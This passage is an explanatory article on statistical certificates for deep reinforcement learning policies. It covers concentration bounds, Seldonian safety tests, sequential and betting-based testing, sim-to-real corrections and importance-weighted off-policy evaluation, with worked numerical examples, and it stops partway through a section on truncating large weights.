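# Statistical performance guarantees for deep neural network policies: how tight they are and how much data they need

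## What a performance certificate says and when it is informative

A performance certificate is a statistical guarantee about how well, or how safely, a policy behaves on average. A policy is a decision-making program that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, the policy is a neural network with thousands to billions of adjustable weights. Nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave, so developers run it and report an average score. But over a finite number of runs, a policy can score above its true average by luck. A certificate gives a lower bound on the true average, and the bound is wrong only with a small probability that the user chooses in advance.

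Suppose a network steers a delivery cart around a warehouse. At each step it receives sensor readings and assigns a probability to each of four actions: forward, left, right and stop. One shift is an episode, and the record of its situations, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The cart has ten parcels to deliver and earns a reward of 0.1 for each one delivered, so its return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, lies between 0 and 1. (Many applications discount later rewards and rescale the sum to fit the same range.) The expected return is the average over infinitely many shifts, a fixed number that no one can observe. The warehouse owner wants the expected return to be at least 0.70, the threshold, and accepts a 5 per cent chance (δ, or delta, = 0.05) that the data will be misleading.

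### From an average to a bound

The finished policy works 100 shifts and earns a mean return of 0.80. The true mean may be lower, and a concentration inequality is a theorem about how much lower. It requires that each return lie in a known range, here of width 1, and that the shifts be independent. No single shift can then move the average by more than 0.01, and lucky and unlucky shifts tend to cancel. Without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, the inequality gives a margin by which the average exceeds the true mean with probability at most δ. Subtracting that margin from the average gives a lower bound on the true mean. The margin shrinks with more samples, grows in proportion to the width of the range, and grows slightly as δ gets smaller.

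This distance is the margin. For the cart, Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest theorem of this kind, gives a margin of 0.12, so the certified expected return is 0.68. This is below the required 0.70, so the owner's procedure must return no policy, which the literature calls "No Solution Found". The cart's true mean may well be 0.80, so this result does not show that the cart is bad. If the owner had planned 400 shifts from the start and seen the same average, the margin would have been 0.06 and the certified expected return 0.74, enough to pass.

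With only two shifts, the margin would be 0.87 and the bound −0.07. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds no information, because the owner already knew that a return cannot fall below 0. The bound of 0.68 also led to a refusal, but it is informative because it gives the owner good reason to reject the idea that the cart delivers only half its parcels.

### When a valid bound is useless

The bounds of 0.68 and −0.07 are equally valid, because both come from a method that errs with probability at most δ. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always gave a lower bound of 0 would never err. A certificate's usefulness depends on the size of its margin, which can vary greatly on the same data.

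Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, gave an extreme case. They took 100,000 trajectories from mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must get up a hill. One policy had produced the trajectories and they wanted a floor under the return of another, so they reweighted each return to correct for the difference. The reweighted average was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then computed 95 per cent lower bounds with four inequalities:

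| Inequality | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole spread of the sample | 0.055 |
| Their own, which cuts off extreme values | 0.154 |

All four bounds are valid, but the first two are vacuous because their inequalities depend on the largest possible reweighted return, which was about 2.5 billion. The largest in the data was only about 316.

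Deep policies have the same problem even without reweighting. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) froze networks that control simulated robots and ran each for 10,000 new episodes per test setting. For one training method, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of about 300 points on both a walking task, SafetyAnt, and a navigation task, SafetyPointGoal. Given their confidence level and episode count, that margin implies an assumed return range about 20,000 points wide. On SafetyAnt the mean return was 2,880.78, so the certified lower bound of 2,580.78 is informative. On SafetyPointGoal the mean was 21.72 and the lower bound was −278.27. When GS and colleagues added heavy noise to that robot's sensors and motors, its mean return fell to 0.95. That is still far above −278.27, so a certificate at that level does not show whether the policy works.

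The same SafetyPointGoal episodes supported a tight certificate for a different quantity. GS and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if the robot missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. The policy failed in 2.87 per cent of episodes, and they could certify a true failure rate of at most 3.28 per cent. Each episode is scored as either 0 or 1, so the range is as narrow as it can be. Whoever writes the claim can therefore partly control how tight it is before collecting any data, by choosing what to measure and what range to declare for it.

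### The Seldonian requirement

Certificates of this kind for learned policies go back to 2015. In his dissertation, Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented as a new problem the task of bounding a policy's performance from data that other policies had collected. A companion to the mountain car paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three authors, turned the bound into an algorithm that proposes policies: the user picks a threshold and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the threshold with probability at most δ. Two years later Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea from low returns to any undesirable behaviour that a user can measure, and from policies to other kinds of machine learning. The version in *Science*, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent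 machines* (2019), is the standard reference. They named the framework Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Its central requirement is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

- D is the dataset. It is random, because another month of collection would have produced different records, and it is the only random input to the formula.
- a is the algorithm, a function that takes a dataset and returns a solution. So a(D) is the solution that this dataset leads to, here a policy.
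- g measures undesirable behaviour, and the user defines it. A value above 0 is unacceptable; 0 or less is acceptable. For the cart, g is 0.70 minus the policy's expected return.
- δ is the largest probability of an unacceptable solution that the user will tolerate.
- Pr is the probability over all the datasets that might have arisen.

For reinforcement learning, the 2019 paper defines g as the expected score of the policy already in use minus that of the new policy, with a score that the user chooses. Thomas and colleagues tested this on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a score that penalised low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective also penalised it, while the algorithm with the safety constraint never did. The policy was a simple dose calculator, so the experiment provides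 little evidence about deep networks. The safety-constrained algorithm was also what they call quasi-Seldonian, meaning that to get smaller margins it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed.

A failure-rate certificate contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. GS and colleagues accept a policy only if its failure rate is certified, at 90 per cent confidence, to be at most 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is part of g and describes how often the policy may fail in use, while the 90 per cent is 1 − δ and describes how strong the evidence is. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent would make the test harder to pass without changing how often a given policy fails.

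An algorithm usually meets the requirement by splitting the data into two parts. It uses the first part to search for a single candidate that performs well and that it predicts will pass a safety test. For the test, it uses the second part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's g. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most 0, and otherwise returns no candidate. The 2015 policy-improvement algorithm and the 2019 regression algorithms all used a fifth of the data for selection and the rest for the test.

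The guarantee comes entirely from the test in the third step, whatever method produced the candidate, so the framework can be used with networks that no one can analyse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same three steps to language models, where g is the expected harmfulness of a model's responses. The test can also be used alone, as in *CORE-RL*, where a buyer checks a policy from an outside vendor. It then determines whether to accept the policy but provides no way to improve it.

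The formal definition counts a refusal as acceptable behaviour, so an algorithm that always refuses satisfies the requirement perfectly, as Thomas and colleagues point out. They add that refusing makes sense mainly where a user can keep using an existing policy. A physician can keep the current insulin doses, for example, but some applications need a new decision and have no existing policy to use instead.

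### What the probability covers

A certificate at δ = 0.05 means that the algorithm has at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a policy whose expected return is below the threshold. If 1,000 warehouses each collected their own data and ran the same algorithm, no more than about 50 of them should end up with such a policy. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that one particular policy is good. As the supplement to the 2019 paper explains, once a policy exists, its expected return is either above the threshold or below it, so in this framework the probability that it is good is 0 or 1.

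Those 50 are a share of all 1,000 warehouses, including the ones that were refused a certificate. Among the policies that pass, the share of bad ones can be much higher. If all of a developer's candidates are below the threshold, the test wrongly passes at most 5 per cent of them, but every policy that passes is bad. A certificate is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a process that often produces good candidates, and the formula does not take into account how often that happens.

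δ is a ceiling on the error rate, and the actual rate can be far lower. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* tested a concentration bound on simulated data with the kind of heavy tail that reweighted returns have. The allowed error rate was 5 per cent, but the bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. Its margin was therefore wider than necessary, and a wider margin requires more data or leads to more refusals. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to guarantee the expected value. Such guarantees are tighter on average but permit occasional violations.

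### Three sources of evidence

A certificate can be computed from fresh runs of the finished policy, a log of what other policies did, or the data used to train the policy. The effect of the number of actions, the length of an episode and the size of the network depends strongly on which source is used.

| Source | Number of actions | Episode length | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs of the finished policy | No effect | Only through the range of the return and the time per run | No effect |
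| Logs from other policies | More actions usually mean less overlap with the log | Overlap can shrink exponentially | No direct effect if the policy was fixed beforehand |
| The policy's own training data | As for logs, if earlier versions of the policy collected it | As for logs, in the same case | A larger network gives training more ways to fit chance |

With fresh runs, each episode is reduced to one number, and the inequality needs only those numbers. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that, for networks that handle many related tasks, the number of samples needed depends on the confidence the user chooses, not on the dimensions of the states and actions or the training method. Their certificates for simulated walking robots were close to the success levels they measured separately with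 ten million trajectories per environment. A small number of episodes can be enough for a modest claim. GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, regardless of the network. However, someone has to run the policy before it is certified, either in a simulator or in the world.

Logs avoid that risk, but they help only if the old policy took the actions the new one would take often enough. If the old policy chose at random between two actions at each step, and the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, about one logged episode in a million matches the new policy for all 20 steps. With four actions, it is about one in a trillion. Importance weights, which correct for how likely each policy was to take the logged actions, keep the estimate right on average but make it vary widely. *Bootstrapping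 with Models* (2016) concludes that such methods need too much data to be used where data is scarce, as in robotics. The problem is smaller when the two policies are similar. In a simulated advertising task with two actions and 20 steps, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million logged trajectories to certify that a new policy would earn more clicks than the old one, when the true gain was about 12 per cent.

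If a certificate reuses the training data, its bound depends on the size of the network. Training searches for a policy that does well on those data, so the chosen policy's score on them is partly luck. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* shows that if an algorithm tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes, its error rate can reach 2δ. In general, the error rate is bounded by δ times the number of policies in the search, so at δ = 0.05 a search over twenty policies leaves no guarantee. A network with 1,000 weights, each limited to two values, can represent up to 2^1,000 policies. PAC-Bayes bounds replace this count with a milder penalty that grows with the distance between the trained network and a reference fixed in advance, but for large networks the penalty can still exceed the whole range of possible scores, which makes the bound uninformative.

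Readers cannot tell from a method's name which source of data it uses. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) fits a PAC-Bayes bound for a deep control policy at δ = 0.025, but it uses data from 100 new episodes run after training and checks the result on another 100.

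## Certifying a finished policy by running it

### Why the size of the network drops out

A bound computed from fresh runs of a frozen policy needs only the return of each episode. The network's weights, layers and number of actions affect the distribution of returns, but the bound doesn't require information about them because the theorems hold for every distribution on the declared range.

Network size matters only if someone also uses the test episodes to choose the policy. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give Hoeffding's inequality for both cases. For a single policy, fixed before the test, and n independent episodes with returns between 0 and 1, the margin is

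margin = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

If the developer picks the policy from N candidates by their scores on those same episodes, it grows to

margin = √( ln(N/δ) / 2n )

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks. If training could have picked any of them based on its score on the test episodes, a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 would require about 1.1 billion episodes. If the network is frozen before testing, N is 1 and the same margin requires 150 episodes.

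The test episodes must play no part in training or in the choice between saved versions of the network. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a network proposes control actions in place of a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem. For the certificate, the experimenters draw new starting states, independently of training and model selection, and run both controllers from each. They certify how often the system applies the network's proposals and how far, on average, its cost differs from the slower controller's. To keep the probability that either bound fails to at most δ, they allow δ/2 for each. Splitting δ this way widens each margin only from 0.039 to 0.043 at 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05.

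### Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and the exact binomial bound

At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.122 after 100 episodes, 0.039 after 1,000 and 0.012 after 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes, while raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at the same margin takes only 2.3 times as many.

The formula ignores how much the returns vary. A warehouse cart that usually finishes within one parcel of its average gets the same margin as a cart that delivers everything on half its shifts and nothing on the rest, although a few shifts reveal far more about the steady one. The empirical Bernstein bound makes use of this through V, the variance of the returns in the sample. Maurer and Pontil's version is

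margin = √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The square-root term is small when the returns vary little. The rest of the formula is there mostly because V has to be estimated from the same episodes, and it doesn't shrink when the returns vary less. For a cart with V = 0.01, the margin after 1,000 episodes is 0.017, less than half of Hoeffding's. After 100 episodes it is 0.114, only slightly smaller than Hoeffding's, and 0.087 of that comes from the rest of the formula. At 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the smaller margin once V exceeds about 0.12.

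When each episode either succeeds or fails, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, from which the Clopper-Pearson bound is calculated exactly. The upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is δ. If no episode fails, this rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 3/n at δ = 0.05. For small robot tests, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives upper bounds of 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50.

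GS and colleagues chose this exact bound over the textbook one that treats the failure rate as normally distributed, because the exact bound holds at every sample size and every true failure rate. The textbook interval has zero width when nothing fails, so it would certify a failure rate of 0 after a few episodes without a failure. The exact bound requires independent episodes. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state before each one. Independence is harder to ensure on a physical robot, since trials can share an operator, a set-up or a long continuous run.

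| Bound at δ = 0.05 | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Empirical Bernstein, V = 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.052 | 0.014 |
| Empirical Bernstein, V = 0.01 | 0.114 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Exact binomial, no failures | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The choice of bound matters a lot when there are few trials. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot policy that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. A variant of the binomial bound, which is slightly tighter because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count, certifies a success rate of 0.641. From the same trials, Hoeffding's inequality certifies 0.587 and empirical Bernstein only 0.419. The developer has to choose the bound before seeing the data. Reporting the best of the three is valid only if each is computed with a third of δ.

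### Intervals from betting

Evaluations often produce returns that take more than two values, but too few of them for empirical Bernstein to work well. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) derive intervals for this case by setting up a betting game for each possible value of the mean.

Suppose that the owner of the cart wants to rule out an expected return of 0.70. The owner starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and chooses a stake λ before each shift. After the shift, the money is multiplied by

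1 + λ × (return − 0.70)

If the expected return is 0.70, the game is fair, and no choice of stakes can make the money grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 1/δ = 20 units. So if it does reach 20, the owner can reject 0.70. The same stakes would have earned even more against any lower mean, so the owner can reject those values too and certify 0.70 as a lower bound.

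Suppose half the shifts return 0.7, half return 0.9, and the owner always stakes λ = 1. A return of 0.7 leaves the money unchanged and a return of 0.9 raises it by 20%, so it passes 20 after 34 shifts. At the same average return, Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 shifts to certify 0.70, and empirical Bernstein needs nearly 120. Betting has less of an advantage when returns vary more. If the cart delivers everything on four shifts in five and nothing on the other, even the best constant stake takes about 117 shifts.

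To find the full interval, a computer plays one game for each candidate mean and keeps the candidates for which the money has stayed below 20. The stakes can change from shift to shift in response to earlier returns, so the interval adapts to the variance without a separate allowance for the error in estimating it. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the betting intervals were much narrower than the older ones for skewed data with low variance, and about as wide for fair coin flips.

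The exact binomial bound is the natural choice for bounding a failure rate from a fixed number of episodes. For graded returns, the betting bound is usually the tightest, and empirical Bernstein is a simpler substitute when there are thousands of episodes and their returns vary little. Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ, so it is useful for planning a test before collecting data. It is also hard to improve on when returns sit near the two ends of the range.

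### What rare catastrophes cost

With the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05, certifying a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 episodes without a failure, and certifying one below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million failure-free episodes to certify the 1 in 1,000 rate, because it does not tighten when the failure rate is near zero.

These are the minimum numbers of episodes. A developer who wants to pass at the 1-in-1,000 level even with one failure must plan for about 4,740 episodes, or about 6,300 to allow for two failures.

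Running 30,000 episodes may take an afternoon in a simulator, but testing on the road can take prohibitively long. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Retraining the network produces a new policy, so in principle the count would have to start again from zero.

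Simulation can reduce the amount of testing needed by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and then weighting the results to correct for the difference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that researchers have used this approach for self-driving policies, but that the guarantee is biased if the simulator's distribution of situations doesn't match the real one. The real distribution is hard to measure for the rarest failures.

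### Looking at the data more than once

All the sample sizes above assume that testers fix the number of episodes in advance and compute the bound once. They are often tempted to add episodes after a policy narrowly misses certification, because discarding 100 shifts seems wasteful when another 100 might settle whether it passes.

A policy that fails in exactly 1 episode in 1,000 should not pass a test for a lower failure rate. If the tester plans 2,995 episodes and allows no failures, the policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. Suppose the tester sees one failure and extends the run to 4,740 episodes, the correct number for a test that allows one failure. Each test is valid by itself, but the policy now has two ways to pass, and its probability of passing rises to 7.6 per cent. If the tester instead restarts the count after every failure and waits for 2,995 clean episodes in a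 row, the policy is certain to pass eventually, after about 20 attempts on average.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, used simulated comparisons of two robot policies to demonstrate the problem. They repeated Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, as the trials came in. The false positive rate rose above the 5 per cent the test is supposed to guarantee.

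Betting avoids this, because Ville's theorem limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20, however many shifts are run. The owner can check after every shift, stop as soon as the policy passes, or extend a disappointing run. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid, and the resulting series of intervals a confidence sequence. Because these intervals have to hold at every sample size, each must be somewhat wider than one built for that size alone.

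A tester who sets a maximum number of trials in advance can recover part of that loss. Snyder and colleagues' test, STEP, spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials up to that maximum and computes beforehand which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point. STEP compares a new policy with a baseline rather than certifying it against a fixed number. A comparison test can still certify that a new policy is at least as good as the one already in use, which is the claim Thomas and colleagues certify in their 2019 framework.

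| Comparison | Success rates | Limit per policy | STEP decided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 trials per policy |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 trials per condition |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two sizes of Octo | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 trials per policy |

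(The cube comparison used δ = 0.01 and the others δ = 0.05. Octo and OpenVLA are large neural networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions.)

Raising the limit for the towel task from 50 trials to 500 delayed the decision only from trial 19 to trial 23, so evaluators can set a generous limit without running many more trials. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a gap of 8 or 9 percentage points would take a limit of about 500 trials per policy, whereas robotics papers typically report between 10 and 60. Many published improvements of that size could therefore easily be due to chance.

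### Getting more from each robot trial

Physical trials are slow and someone has to reset the scene each time, so recent work tries to learn more from each trial. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of a policy's performance using as few runs as possible. This also provides a guarantee about bad runs, which an average can hide.

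Another option is to score partial success. A success rate treats a robot that completes 90 per cent of a task the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two policies with a betting test, N-SCORE, that accepts any score between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials, the test multiplies the bettor's money by 1 plus the stake times the difference between the two scores. On data from more than 4,500 runs on physical robots and 2,000 in simulation, N-SCORE needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size and up to 50 per cent fewer than the best sequential tests that count only successes. The savings depend on the size of the gap between the policies and on how informative the partial scores are.

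Simulated runs are easy to collect but can differ from what the real robot does. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses a small number of real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. It tests some objects both on the robot and in simulation, and many others only in simulation. The estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference between scores (real minus simulated) on the objects tested both ways. If the simulated scores are 0.1 too high, the correction removes that 0.1 on average, and a betting-based confidence interval accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

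One experiment tested how well a neural network policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate would handle other objects. The researchers ran the policy on the robot five times with each of about 120 objects. To see what a test with 60 objects would show, they drew 60 of these at random, 100 times, and combined each draw with up to 700 further objects in simulation. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the policy's mean score had an average width of 0.187 with the real runs alone and 0.16 with the simulations added. Narrowing the interval that much without simulation would have taken about a third more real runs.

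The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. In this experiment the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With π0, a general-purpose robot network, it was 0.59 for one set of starting positions, and the saving fell to about 20 per cent. For an easier set of positions the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations did not help. Running more simulations cannot make up for a poor match, because the uncertainty in the correction limits how narrow the interval can get. The method had reached that limit by 5,000 simulated runs, and a further 45,000 made no difference.

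The experiment also may not satisfy the theorem's assumption that all the objects come from the same distribution. The extra simulated objects came from a public library of 3D models, while the 120 or so real ones were mostly toy kitchen items. The researchers filtered the library for similar objects, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not establish it.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulation without such an assumption. Before each real trial, the tester uses a large bank of simulated results to choose the stake. Only the real outcome changes the tester's money. A misleading simulator therefore leads to bad bets and a wide interval, but the probability that the interval excludes the true mean remains at most δ after any number of trials. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, the intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower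 than those of existing methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 trials or fewer. A companion note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), sets out the construction for any fixed policy whose score lies between 0 and 1.

### Searching until a policy passes

The methods so far test an existing policy, whereas *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds the test into training. The algorithm trains a network on a small set of simulated scenarios by randomly perturbing its weights and moving towards the versions that score best. It then freezes the network and runs it on new random scenarios. A scenario counts as a failure if the policy breaks a safety rule or earns less than a declared minimum return. If there are failures, the algorithm adds some of them to the training set and continues training. Otherwise, it returns the policy with a certificate that, at 99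 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of scenarios would be failures.

They tested it on simulated robots that have to run without falling. For Humanoid, the hardest of these tasks, the certified minimum return was 12,240. Published deep reinforcement learning methods report averages of up to 11,888 on the same task, so the certificate did not require giving up performance there. It did on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the certified minimum was 6,505 and the best published average is 10,133.

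The test only limits falls and low returns together to 1 per cent of scenarios, so it does not support Curcio and colleagues' statement that the Humanoid policy never falls, whatever its initial state. The certificate also applies only to the simulator, and they leave transfer to physical robots for future work.

Repeated testing raises the problem of multiple looks again. Each candidate faces new scenarios, so each test is valid by itself, but a long search gives bad candidates many chances to pass. Curcio and colleagues do not describe a correction for this, but their tests are probably large enough to make up for it. A single test at these settings requires 459 scenarios in a row without a failure, and they report using well over 1,000. A policy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 1,000 scenarios without a failure, so even after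 200 attempts the total chance of passing a bad policy would be below 1 per cent.

Policies trained without such a test usually fail it. Curcio and colleagues ran the safety part of the check on 25 ready-made policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained networks, and only 6 passed, none of them among the four Humanoid policies. Training a Humanoid policy that does pass took about 10,900 processor-hours, or 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while the standard methods take 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

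## Certifying a policy from logged data with importance weights

When a new policy is too risky to run, we can evaluate it using a log of another policy's decisions. Importance weighting adjusts how much each logged episode counts, based on how likely the new policy would be to produce it.

### The weighted return

Suppose the warehouse cart meets one junction per shift. The old policy turns left or right with equal probability, while the new one turns left with probability 0.9. The average return is 0.8 for left-turn shifts and 0.3 for right-turn shifts, so the new policy's expected return is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. To calculate this from the old log, the owner multiplies the return of each left-turn shift by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and that of each right-turn shift by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Left-turn and right-turn shifts each make up half the log, so the weighted returns average ½ × 1.8 × 0.8 + ½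 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.75.

For an episode with T decisions, the weight is the probability of the whole trajectory under the target policy (the one to be certified) divided by its probability under the behaviour policy (the one that collected the log). Each probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for the first situation and every later one. The environment is the same for both policies, so its terms cancel:

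w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the target policy's probability of action a in situation s, and π_b(a|s) is the behaviour policy's. The calculation requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities but not a model of the environment.

The weighted return is w times the episode's return R. Its average over the trajectories τ that the behaviour policy produces is

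Σ Pr_b(τ) × [Pr_π(τ) / Pr_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr_π(τ) × R(τ)

and the right-hand side is the target policy's expected return. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. If it never takes some of them, the left-hand sum leaves out part of what the target policy would do. Returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 are never negative, so the omission can only lower the average. As Thomas and colleagues show, a lower bound computed from such a log is still valid.

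### How fast the weights spread out

The average weight is 1, even if a few weights are enormous and millions are close to zero. The mean squared weight measures how uneven they are. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, show that for returns between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted average is at most the mean squared weight divided by the number of episodes, N. The effective sample size is N divided by the mean squared weight, and is roughly the number of direct runs that would be as informative as the logged episodes. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is N.

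Networks that control robots usually output a mean for each motor command, to which training adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose that two such policies have the same σ and that their means differ by Δ in each of d action dimensions at every step. One dimension at one step contributes a factor of exp((Δ/σ)²) to the mean squared weight. The factors multiply, so over T steps

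mean squared weight = exp(dT(Δ/σ)²)

Two standard simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the humanoid, have 6 and 17 action dimensions and episodes of 1,000 steps. If Δ/σ is 0.1, the policies differ by a tenth of the noise in each command, which would be hard to see in a single action. But over a whole episode, the mean squared weight is about 10^26 for the half-cheetah and 10^74 for the humanoid. The table gives the effective sample size of a log of one million episodes.

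| Δ/σ | 6 action dimensions | 17 action dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10^−20 | 10^−68 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 10^−12 |
| 0.03 | 4,500 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 91,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 550,000 | 180,000 |

Metelli and colleagues also derive a lower bound that does not require the weights to be bounded. With returns between 0 and 1, its margin is √((1 − δ) / (δ × effective sample size)), so a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 requires an effective sample size of 1,900. A million logged episodes give that effective sample size only if Δ/σ is at most 0.032 with 6 dimensions or 0.019 with 17. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin with 150 direct runs of the policy.

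Analysts may not be able to tell from the log how bad the overlap is. They usually estimate the effective sample size as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This estimate can never be below 1, even when the true value is 10^−20. With 6 dimensions and Δ/σ = 0.1, a typical weight is about 10^−13, and the average of a million weights will usually be below 0.01 instead of near 1. Any policy would then appear to have a return close to zero, so if the logged quantity were harm, a dangerous policy would appear safe. An average weight far from 1 is therefore an easy-to-compute warning sign, although an average near 1 does not prove that the overlap is good.

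### Noise levels and deterministic policies

A change in the noise can matter as much as a change in the mean. Developers often reduce the exploration noise before deploying a policy. If the means stay the same and the target policy has 10 per cent less noise than the behaviour policy, the mean squared weight for the half-cheetah is about 10^48. If the target policy has more noise, the weights have no upper limit. Metelli and colleagues' analysis of normal distributions implies that the mean squared weight is infinite when the target policy's variance is at least twice the behaviour policy's.

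Switching off the noise makes the policy deterministic. A behaviour policy that draws its actions from a continuous range has zero probability of taking exactly the action the deterministic policy would take, so no amount of logged data is enough. Metelli and colleagues avoid this by putting the randomness in the network's weights. They draw these weights from a normal distribution at the start of each episode, and the network then acts deterministically. The importance weight is the ratio between two such distributions, so it doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

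However, the number of network weights takes its place. One network that Metelli and colleagues tested had four inputs, three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 neurons, and one output, or about 6,850 weights in total. Shifting each of these by a tenth of its standard deviation gives a mean squared importance weight of about 10^30. This is an exception to the rule that the size of a fixed network does not affect a bound from logged data. Metelli and colleagues found that the exact penalty made training with deep networks too cautious, so they replaced it with an approximation, which removes the guarantee.

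Let C be the largest ratio of the evaluated policy's probability for an action to the logging policy's. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the weight of a T-step episode can be as large as C^T, and that the error of an estimate from N episodes grows with √(C^T / N). Over 1,000 steps, C^T is about 2.7 if C is 1.001, about 21,000 if C is 1.01, and about 10^41 if C is 1.1. C^T stays moderate only if C is within roughly 1/T of 1.

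Their example of this waste has one situation and two actions. A behaviour policy that picks at random tries both actions often, so even a fairly small log is enough to estimate the value of each. But importance weighting compares whole sequences of actions, and the log rarely contains a long sequence that matches a deterministic target policy at every step. Estimators that don't weight whole sequences can use the smaller log, but they require further assumptions.

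Those assumptions often fail when people are part of the environment. In *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) study how late deliveries affect Uber's food customers, whose beliefs and preferences are not in the log. They note that without this information, the variance of generic off-policy methods usually grows exponentially with the length of the period. They estimate only the long-run effect of slightly raising or lowering the rate of delays, a change small enough to evaluate from the log.

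### Cutting off the largest weights

In the mountain-car comparison, two standard inequalities gave bounds far below zero even though the episodes had only 20 steps. Thomas and colleagues chose the target policy by shifting a mediocre behaviour policy in the direction that training would have taken it. They calculated the largest possible weighted return by assuming that the most extreme action ratio, just under 3, could occur at every step.

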